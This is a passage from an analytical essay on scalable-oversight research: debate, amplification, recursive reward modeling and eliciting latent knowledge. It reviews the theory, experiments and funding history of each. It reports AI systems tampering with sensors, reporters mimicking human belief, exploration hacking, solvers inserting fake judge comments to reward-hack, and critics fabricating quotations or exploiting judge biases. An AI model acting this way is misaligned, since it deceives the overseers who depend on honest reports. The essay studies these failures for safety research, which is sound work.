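They had no such fix for obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct one in formal logic. A debater who has to defend a false claim F picks a statement A that has about an even chance of being true. He then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but neither he nor his opponent knows which. He defends each claim in the same way, using another uncertain statement to split it in two. A true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds of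 splitting, he has a proof with 1,024 steps and one error, and he doesn't know where the error is.

Suppose for simplicity that the proof has 1,000 steps. The honest opponent knows that F is false, so there must be an error somewhere. If she could tell in each round which half of the remaining steps contained it, she would find it in ten rounds. If she has to guess each time, her chance of ending at the right step is about 1 in 1,000. The judge does little better by checking steps at random. Ten checks give him a 1% chance of finding the error, and he would need 500 for an even chance.

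The judge can't simply side with whoever doubts a long proof, because honest debaters need long proofs too. Suppose the honest debater presents 1,000 correct steps and the liar says one must be wrong but can't say which. To the judge, this looks the same as a liar presenting a flawed proof whose error the honest debater can't locate. If the judge checks ten random steps, the correct proof will always pass, but a proof with one wrong step in 1,000 will also pass 99% of the time. A judge who began with even odds and found no errors in ten steps would be only 50.25% confident that the proof was the honest one.

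Barnes and Christiano also give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime but that the debaters cannot factor. The liar claims it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if she could reliably tell which, she could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They found no comparable way to expose the liar in the physics debates. The honest arguments there were also long, each reaching about 30 claims before the researchers had written out even half of it, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

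This limits how far the 2018 theorem applies. The PSPACE result, and the NEXP result for cross-examination, assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly the problems for which someone can write a proof of manageable length that a judge can check with some random sampling. Debate could still help with arguments too long for an unaided person, but only if the models can write them out and check them.

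Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might be too hard to compute. The experiments added evidence that a dishonest debater can often deliberately cause this problem in debates held in ordinary language.

Random checks can still catch errors in some long arguments. If a conclusion can be wrong only when at least 100 of the argument's 1,000 steps are wrong, then checking 30 random steps has about a 96% chance of finding an error when the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano were willing to trust arguments that are either short enough to search for errors or robust in this way. They believed many important decisions are supported by neither kind.

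### The same problem in amplification

Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments might be an important limitation for both debate and amplification. Both methods divide a large question into small ones, and Barnes told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the methods are closely related. Obfuscated arguments would support the merit explanation if they affected only debate, or affected amplification more severely, but this evidence suggests neither.

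A reply beneath their post sketches how the same problem could affect amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. In the transit example, the official might ask whether each of 1,000 construction contracts is sound. One is unsound, but the model can't reliably judge contracts. Her combined answer is wrong, yet the tree of questions looks just like a good one unless somebody works through all of it. The reply promised a full post on the subject. A reader who later couldn't find that post asked whether this problem was why interest in amplification had declined, but nobody in the thread answered.

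Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the problem affects both amplification and constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback on outputs according to written principles. He thought it fairly likely, though not certain, that all such methods would run into it once people can no longer reliably supervise the models, and he said there was no good solution. On this account, recursive reward modeling is vulnerable too, since its helpers may approve parts of a plan that they cannot assess.

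### Knowledge that people cannot follow

Christiano switched problems because of a different objection. Barnes and Christiano had distinguished between knowing something by reasoning through steps and knowing it by learning patterns from many examples. Debate can check the steps, but it is less suited to checking a physicist's feeling, after solving hundreds of problems, that one approach will get messy. In "Inaccessible information" (2020), Christiano had discussed the general concern that a model may use facts that its developers can't check or train it to report.

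*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this into a precise problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor would have to account for this to forecast the picture correctly, so in some sense it contains the information that the diamond is gone. Developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

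People can supply the right answers only for cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. When a simple robbery fails in plain view, both report that the diamond is safe. When a sophisticated robber leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator still reports that the diamond is safe. Nothing in the training data favours the direct translator. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator even fits the data better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

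The report is structured as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a case where it would fail. In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. If people could think of a hundred software flaws, the operator might exploit flaw 9 while an observer checks only 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observer would get this case wrong in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter passes training but still misses an attack that depends on physics no human understands.

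The builder next proposes having AI systems help people understand more. Christiano and colleagues name debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling as ways to train such helpers safely. They assume that these methods work, so that the helpers do science and report their results as honestly as they can. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to fit its data, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with less computation than science requires. Training a model that predicts how proteins fold might take far less computation than training one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. Developers who can use only slightly more computation than an unsafe rival would then run out before their helpers had explained everything the predictor has learned. The human simulator could still give misleading answers about whatever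 remained unexplained.

The objection therefore covers all three agendas by name, and it does not depend on any flaw in their designs. It is also why Christiano changed problems. According to the report, he had studied possible obstacles to debate and amplification and had come to think the most severe ones would remain even if the methods worked as intended. His reason was technical, but it applied equally to the agendas that continued.

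Researchers responded to this objection in very different ways. Christiano worked on the objection itself, while Irving kept working on debate. Leike's team at OpenAI committed to recursive reward modeling eight months after the ELK report. Companies continued to use plain reward modeling, which the objection hardly affects while people can still judge the outputs. The objection can explain why Christiano lost interest in amplification, but not why amplification was the only one of the three proposals to lose its research programme.

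Some of the difference comes from the standard each researcher applied. Christiano and colleagues wanted methods that would work however capable models became, so they rejected a method if they found one plausible way it could fail. They did not claim to have shown that gradient descent can learn things that groups of people doing science cannot, and they allowed that someone might prove the opposite. A researcher who only wants to supervise the next few generations of models could accept every step of the ELK report and still consider debate or amplification worth developing.

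### Repairs to debate

Irving and others returned to the obfuscated arguments problem, and their first major fix was doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2023. The 2018 theorem limited only the judge's work. The new protocols also limit the honest debater's work to a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can take exponentially many. They cover systems that behave partly at random, which the original method for checking simulations could not handle.

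This helps if the honest debater can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. If the argument has 1,000 steps, for example, the debater can defend them without needing more computing power than a much stronger dishonest opponent. It does not help with the harder case that Barnes and Christiano described, where the model can give the correct answer but every argument that a person could follow is too long for the model to produce.

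Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, changes what the opponent has to do. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a prover breaks a conclusion into subclaims and an estimator assigns a probability to each. The estimator no longer has to find the error in the flawed 1,000-step proof. It can give every step a 99.9% chance of being right, which fairly describes what anyone in the debate knows. To beat those estimates, the prover would have to know more about where the error is, and it doesn't. The protocol is meant to make obfuscated arguments lose, whereas under the older rules they could force a draw.

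The protocol works only under a stability assumption, which is that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A proof that needs all 1,000 of its steps does not meet this condition. If every step is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each step has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 37%. An argument that needs any 900 of its 1,000 steps would hardly be affected by the same change.

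The protocol gives no answer when an argument is unstable, so instability does not cause it to return a false one. In theorists' terms, the repair protects soundness (false answers do not win) but weakens completeness (true answers can win). The safety case sketch acknowledges that the protocol would not be very useful if a large share of the relevant questions had no stable argument.

Barnes admired the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always considered them a problem of completeness, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the new protocol does not solve the examples from the original experiments. She was more hopeful about a protocol that could detect when the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one, or about evidence that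 obfuscated arguments are rare in practice. She conceded that her own debaters might have done better with arguments based on several independent lines of evidence.

Experiments could test whether stable arguments are common. One suggestion from the discussion with Barnes is to ask debaters whether a textbook uses a certain theorem to prove another, when they can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. A liar could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that. If debaters can't find stable arguments even here, the protocol will probably fail to answer many of the questions researchers care about.

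The safety case sketch lists further gaps that a better protocol would not close. Models might avoid trying certain strong arguments during training so that training does not reinforce them, which the sketch calls exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. Ruling this out requires evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards, which the sketch calls an exploration guarantee. The sketch offers several ideas for obtaining one, such as training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, but leaves open how to make any of them reliable. The human judgments at the end of each debate also have to be accurate enough on the questions that come up.

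The sketch also requires less of debate than the 2018 paper did. To keep the stakes low, part of the system works inside an offline data centre that developers regularly reset. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments, which would rule out much of the transit plan. Even with these restrictions, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

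Irving's remark that there is no good solution came a year after prover-estimator debate. He also told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work. He helped write the protocol, so he was presumably not counting its proof, which depends on the stability assumption. Even if the proof no longer needed that assumption, the ELK objection would still stand, because a model may have learned things for which there is no argument that people can understand.

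### Whether debate was easier to repair

One could still defend the merit explanation by arguing that debate was easier to repair than amplification. Debate is a game with explicit rules, so researchers who find a way to win by lying can change the rules or the scoring, as Barnes did several times. Complexity theorists have also long studied similar games between provers and verifiers. Amplification has no opponent rewarded for exposing a bad set of subquestions, so a researcher who wanted to discourage obfuscation would have to add one.

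But Irving and colleagues had already considered ways to combine debate with amplification in 2018, and Barnes discusses obfuscated arguments as a problem for any method that repeatedly breaks questions down. Some of the repairs to debate might therefore work for amplification too. For example, a person working with copies of a model could ask for probabilities instead of definite answers, and refuse to draw a conclusion that depends on all of them being nearly certain. Like prover-estimator debate, this would be an incomplete solution. There seems to be no comparable series of repaired protocols for amplification, so we do not know whether it is hard to repair or has had less attention.

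The repairs to debate share authors, which supports the view that debate lasted because it had someone to repair it. Irving co-wrote doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and the safety case sketch, and Brown-Cohen worked with him on both protocols. The first of these repairs came nearly three years after obfuscated arguments were described. During that time, a research programme that depended only on its results would have had little to support it.

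Christiano's case complicates this, because amplification also had a capable proponent when the objections appeared. He too looked for repairs, including imitative generalization, which searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. In the ELK report, he and his co-authors found a counterexample to imitative generalization, since the best picture might contain nothing that people recognize as a diamond. So an agenda needs a proponent who still thinks it is the right thing to work on, and Christiano no longer did. His judgment is evidence against amplification and equally against debate, which he had also helped to invent.

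On balance, the theoretical record supports the view that agendas last because of their proponents more than the view that they last because of their merits. Debate's formal structure is a real advantage, and probably made it more attractive to the theorists who stayed with it. But neither of the main objections applied only to amplification, and researchers have so far answered just one of them for debate, and only partially.

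## Whether experiments favoured the proposals that lasted

Amplification and debate both did well in their first tests, so those results don't show that debate and reward modeling outlasted amplification on merit. Researchers ran few further tests of amplification. Debate later had disappointing results with human debaters, but the people working on it continued until the results improved.

### Amplification's few tests

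Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five problems with exact answers. In one, the model was given a way of shuffling 64 items and had to predict where a particular item would be after up to 63 such shuffles. A short program stood in for the person and split the question into smaller ones. For example, it split finding an item's position after 32 shuffles into finding its position after 16 and then finding where 16 more would take it. Another problem was to find the shortest route through a network. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model directly on correct answers.

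Amplification learned the problems with at worst a modest slowdown, although each question took about twice the computation. It also needed much less supervision. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification called on the supervising program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem. This saving matters because a person would have to answer those calls in real use. The tests showed that training can stay stable while its target keeps changing, but they showed this only for problems that split neatly into parts.

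In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested the human part that the program had replaced. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then backed the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each participant judged one step of the argument without seeing the others. Ought accepted a claim only if its participants found every step likely.

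Participants who saw only the claims guessed correctly on 20 of 51. With subclaims and quotations, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, or 69%. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose how to combine the judgments, and how strict to be, after seeing the data. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%, and Ought called the method brittle.

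One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. The evidence against the claim was spread through the review, but the second expert could reply only with short quotations. The official with the transit plan would have the same trouble with a risk that is clear only to someone who reads several chapters together.

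Ought expected larger trees of subclaims to do better and hoped to work up to whole collections of books, but it turned to its product instead. When Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the results, a reader asked in a comment what had happened and what it implied for factored cognition. The trial isn't enough to answer that. It found a weak signal in 49 short arguments, which is a better reason to run a bigger trial than to give up.

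OpenAI's 2021 book summaries came closer to a practical use. They matched the quality of human-written summaries for only about 5% of books, though the books were far longer than anything Ought had tried. The project also trained its model with learned rewards, so the result was partly due to reward modeling. Overall, amplification received few tests and did not clearly fail any of them. It succeeded on artificial problems, had inconclusive results in a trial with people, and partly succeeded at summarizing books when combined with reward modeling.

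### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Researchers tested debate more often, and it too began with a success on an artificial problem. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had debaters reveal small parts of an image to a judge who could not see the rest, which helped the judge classify images more accurately. Debates in ordinary language went less well at first. Barnes's human debates had ended with obfuscated arguments. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue over reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns, and the arguments did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

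Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University tried longer debates in 2023, using QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The human debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did not help.

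Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from models in 2024, again using a story hidden from the judges. With debate, AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who had neither the story nor any help. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This was encouraging because more persuasive debaters could instead have become better at defending wrong answers.

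Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debaters by self-play. They also trained the judge so that its stated confidence would match how often it was right. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael explains that this was necessary because the AI judge in an earlier comparison had agreed with a lone consultant about 90% of the time, so consultancy might have looked bad only because the judge was too easily persuaded. With the trained judge, debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

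Most of these judges lacked access to a text, not the ability to assess it. Suppose the official could assess the transit plan but hasn't been given the financing chapter. A debater can settle the matter by quoting the right line. Now suppose she has the whole plan but can't tell a sound tunnel design from a dangerous one. Quoting the design won't help, because she can already read it. She needs an argument that reduces the question to something she can check, and the debaters may not be able to produce one.

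Scalable oversight mostly concerns this second official. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) note that debate's advantage in earlier studies shrank when the judge could see the passage. This suggests some of the gains came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. They also consider consultancy an unfairly weak baseline when the experimenters make the consultant defend an answer it would not have chosen.

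DeepMind's 2024 study included many tasks with no hidden text, in which weaker models judged stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. These tasks are closer to the situation that debate was invented for. Debate still beat consultancy, but by less than in the hidden-text experiments, and it did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

### Judges who are less capable than the debaters

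Newer studies have tried to find out when debate helps such a judge. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model also played a critic who agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models they tried, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

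Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points in the successful pairings, which is useful because accepted mistakes would teach a model to repeat them.

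Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers recorded each judge's beliefs beforehand and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general view of the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

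The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and the two groups ended only about nine points apart. Judges who are right 57.6% of the time on two-option questions are still not much better than chance. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Combining several people's judgments by weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

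Debate helped AI judges less reliably. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. This is a problem for debate as a training method, because training requires more verdicts than people can supply, so developers would mostly have to rely on AI judges. The people in the study had much more to learn from the debaters than these models did, so the results fit what Elasky and colleagues found about critics who know little more than the judge.

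A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues compared oversight in four games, including debate, while varying the skill gap between the overseer and the system it oversaw. At the same gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate. But success fell in all four games as the overseen system got stronger, and the study did not compare debate with amplification.

### Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most of these studies only asked existing models to argue. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training at DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

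A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate condition, the stronger model also acted as a critic, which received more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The researchers did not use the correct answers for training in either condition, only to measure the results.

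Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It inserted fake remarks from the judge or a critic into its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues care more that the accuracy lasted, and for practical purposes they are probably right. Developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when a model has started to get worse, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

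They got this result only after limiting the critic to at most 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. The limit prevented this, but it also stops a critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers limit the players. When they weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver answer the critic offset much of the damage.

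A similar project by Lennie Wells and colleagues used easier mathematics problems and had less reassuring results. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh language. In a longer version of the game, the critic learned to agree with a solution at first and attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. So the judge got worse while the solver it was training got better. That may be acceptable if developers only want the solutions, but it is a poor sign for a method meant to make honest argument win.

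These results leave open whether the critic has to be trained. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each question and up to 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but favouring the strongest critiques made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that a solver can find a fixed critic's weaknesses over a long training run but not through selection among 50 samples. Arcadia also had only 28 questions in its main experiments, and it says a benefit from favouring stronger critiques might appear under stronger optimization.

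All of these debates were short. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that when models debate each other, their accuracy drops and the argument breaks down after a couple of turns. People can debate for hours, and he expects superintelligent models to manage long debates too. Extra turns have also added little in experiments so far. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judge did no worse. Arcadia found that a rebuttal helped with code and visual puzzles but hurt with formal mathematical proofs.

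The number of turns matters because the 2018 theorem gets its strength from it. A debate with only a critique and perhaps a reply is a much weaker method, so its success does not show that long debates would work. Short debates also leave little room for obfuscated arguments, which need many steps to hide an error. Poor results from extra turns are equally weak evidence against debate, since the models may not be good enough yet.

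### Critiques as help for human judges

Recursive reward modeling relies on AI helpers to make people better judges. OpenAI tested this in 2022 by training models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found more flaws in the summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own summaries were also harder to criticize, so helpers may not keep up with the models they check.

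CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 successor, wrote critiques of computer code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, human evaluators preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported problems that did not exist. People working with it found about as many bugs as it found alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. In a separate 2022 experiment at Anthropic, people who could consult an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the chatbot alone or people without it.

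This is the most consistently positive evidence for any of the three agendas, but it covers only the first step of the recursion. Leike and colleagues had worried that small errors by early helpers would grow into large ones, and these experiments could not have detected that.

The newest debate studies also support assisted judgment. Elasky and colleagues found that one independent critique provides most of debate's benefit, and that setup is very close to CriticGPT with an AI judge in place of the person. Debate and critique assistance differ mainly in the critic's incentives. A debater gains when the judge rejects the solution, while a helper is supposed to be useful whether the solution is right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues told some of their critics to confirm correct solutions, but training with the reward still made those critics as adversarial as the rest. They also rewarded a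 critic for convincing the judge of the truth, and it learned slowly.

Companies may have gone further in private. Irving told 80,000 Hours he believes, though he isn't certain, that companies have trained models against the models' own critiques since OpenAI's o1. He thinks this works for some tasks that are hard to verify but eventually breaks down. If he is right, companies make the most use of the part of recursive reward modeling that has the best experimental support.

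### Who ran the experiments

Merit would be a strong explanation if outsiders had tested all three agendas and kept only the good ones. The table shows how closely each team was tied to the people who proposed the ideas.

| Experiments | Where | Tie to the originators |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification on five problems, 2018 | OpenAI | Christiano and Amodei tested their own proposal |
| Debates over images, 2018 | OpenAI | Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested their own proposal |
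| Film-review arguments, 2020 | Ought | Ought had proposed factored cognition |
| Book summaries, 2021 | OpenAI | Christiano and Leike were co-authors |
| Critiques of summaries, 2022, and CriticGPT, 2024 | OpenAI | Leike was a co-author of both |
| Human debates over hidden stories, 2023 | New York University | Bowman, a co-author, also worked at Anthropic, which Amodei runs |
| Model debates over hidden stories, 2024 (Khan) | Several institutions | Some co-authors worked at Anthropic |
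| Debaters trained by self-play, 2024 | New York University | No originator among the authors, but Michael had worked with Bowman |
| Weak judges, 2024, and debate training, 2026 | DeepMind | Brown-Cohen, a co-author of both, had worked with Irving |
| Mathematics debates, 2026 (Wells) | MATS | Pfau, Irving's former colleague at UK AISI, was a mentor |
| Best of many samples, 2026 | Arcadia Alignment | Pfau was a co-author |
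| Code and logic puzzles, 2026 | Palaestra Research | None apparent from the authors |
| Human and AI judges, 2026 | Universities, mostly in Argentina | None apparent from the authors |

At least one researcher also moved between agendas. William Saunders worked on Ought's film-review trial. When Ought stopped testing whether people could combine small judgments, he took his experience to a neighbouring agenda under Leike, and was later first author on OpenAI's 2022 study of critiques.

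Only the last two rows clearly count as independent adoption, and both are recent. They still count in debate's favour, because amplification has nothing similar. Carro and colleagues also took up a suggestion Irving and UK AISI made in 2025, that several judges might do better than one. AISI had wanted people outside alignment research to work on such problems, and in this case it seems to have succeeded.

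However, outsiders' choices also depend on how easy an idea is to find and test. By 2026 debate had well-known results to improve on, standard comparisons such as consultancy, and an active group of researchers who would read the work. A newcomer who wanted to test amplification would have had to start from experiments that were at least five years old. Debate is also fairly easy to try, since a researcher can ask two copies of an existing model to argue and a third model to judge, whereas amplification requires repeated rounds of training. Independent adoption is therefore evidence both that debate was worth testing and that people had kept it easy to find.

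These experiments give little sign that debate does well only when people with ties to its originators test it. DeepMind and Arcadia both have such ties, but DeepMind published the lukewarm findings of 2024, and Arcadia reported that optimizing the critic had no clear effect. The two independent teams each found a benefit in some settings and none in others.

### Whether results came before investment

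The order of events is harder to reconcile with the idea that debate lasted on its merits, because researchers had already decided it was worth pursuing when they made changes to get it to work. The 2022 debates over reading questions produced no significant benefit, yet researchers in the same circle tried again with longer debates. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes plans to train both debaters and judge on questions with known answers, and to have the judge read the whole transcript instead of following a single disputed point.

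UK AISI invested in debate in 2025, after both the encouraging results with a hidden text and DeepMind's weaker results without one. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau calls existing methods "inadequate for scalable oversight", presents a safety case based on debate, and invites researchers to apply for funding to work on what debate still lacked. Resolution's grant came in June 2026, two months before Kenton and colleagues published the best evidence so far that debate training does what its proponents hoped.

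Continuing to work on debate was reasonable, because research has to be funded before at least some of its results arrive, and the theory gave people a reason to persist. But debate has good results partly because it survived. If its supporters had stopped after the null result of 2022, its experimental record would now look worse than amplification's.

Critique assistance fits the merit explanation better than debate does, because CriticGPT followed a successful experiment, whereas the later debate experiments followed a failure. That success was OpenAI's study of summaries, which appeared in June 2022, two months before the alignment team named recursive reward modeling as its main direction for AI-assisted evaluation. But the same team had run the study, under a leader who had favoured the approach since 2018, so the result probably strengthened an existing commitment.

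The end of investment stopped work on amplification before experiments could show whether it worked. Christiano and colleagues had left a convincing demonstration on real tasks to future work, and Ought never got to test the improvements it had listed. A fair comparison would give amplification and debate the same questions, the same judge and the same amount of computation. DeepMind's setup could probably be adapted for this, with the weak judge splitting each mathematics problem into subquestions for the stronger model instead of listening to a critic. None of these studies made that comparison, so their results don't show which method was better.

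## Why reward modeling became standard in deployed systems

Reward modeling became standard because it made language models much more helpful, at little extra cost, on tasks where contractors could tell a good answer from a bad one. That is an achievement, but the problem was easier than the one Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling to solve.

### How the training loop works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict their preferences. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to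 train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. This step used 31,000 requests and no new human judgments. A trained reward model saves a lot of human work because it can score any number of answers without anyone reading them.

The contractors never had to put a number on an answer. The researchers treated each ranking as a set of paired comparisons, so a ranking of nine answers gave them 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model gives answer A a score r(A) and answer B a score r(B). The predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

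P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and chess ratings use a very similar formula. Suppose the official with the transit plan compares two summaries of the financing chapter, and the reward model gives them scores of 2 and 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts a 73% chance that she prefers the first. A gap of 2 would raise that chance to 88%, and a gap of 0 would make it 50%.

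The training loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to her choice. If she picks the first summary, the loss is 0.31. If she picks the second, which the reward model gave only a 27% chance, the loss is 1.31. Training changes the scores to lower the average loss, so the less likely choice moves them nearly three times as strongly as the more likely one.

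Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so a score means nothing by itself. The scores are also only a rough guide to what people want. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time (the match with the example is a coincidence). Reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose judgments they had learned from, and 70% of those made by other contractors.

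Because the reward is imperfect, the last step includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which here is the one that imitated the contractors. For a request x and an answer y, the quantity that training tries to raise is:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer a thousand times more likely, the penalty is about 0.69, so a reward of 2 falls to 1.31. The average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

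The KL penalty is there because the reward model learned mostly from answers by models close to the starting point. It may give a very unusual answer a high score by mistake, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such mistakes. Irving gave 80,000 Hours the example of a Go program that trains only to beat an opponent of fixed strength. It soon learns moves that work against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. The penalty slows this kind of learning but doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

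### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and their co-authors developed the method in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. That summer, according to Irving, Christiano and his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford tried it on language without success. By 2019 a team that included Christiano and Irving had used it to change the style of a model's writing and to produce summaries, and OpenAI researchers improved the summaries in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method of these two projects to requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's service.

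Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and still did so 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The contractors even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that required using only a given text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%).

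The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. This made human feedback a far cheaper way for a company to please customers than building a bigger model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with much the same method and released it in November 2022.

Ouyang and colleagues paid close attention to whether developers would adopt the method. Their first models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, a drop they call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by adding some of the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on to the last training step, and they warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. They told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because those were what the researchers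 really cared about. As a result, InstructGPT usually did what a user asked even when this could cause harm.

Proponents of reward modeling clearly helped it become standard. Christiano and Leike co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and Leike was one of the two team leaders. But the method improved the product so much at such a low cost that it no longer needed an advocate. This is consistent with DeepMind and OpenAI both continuing to use reward models after Leike left.

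### What the products left out

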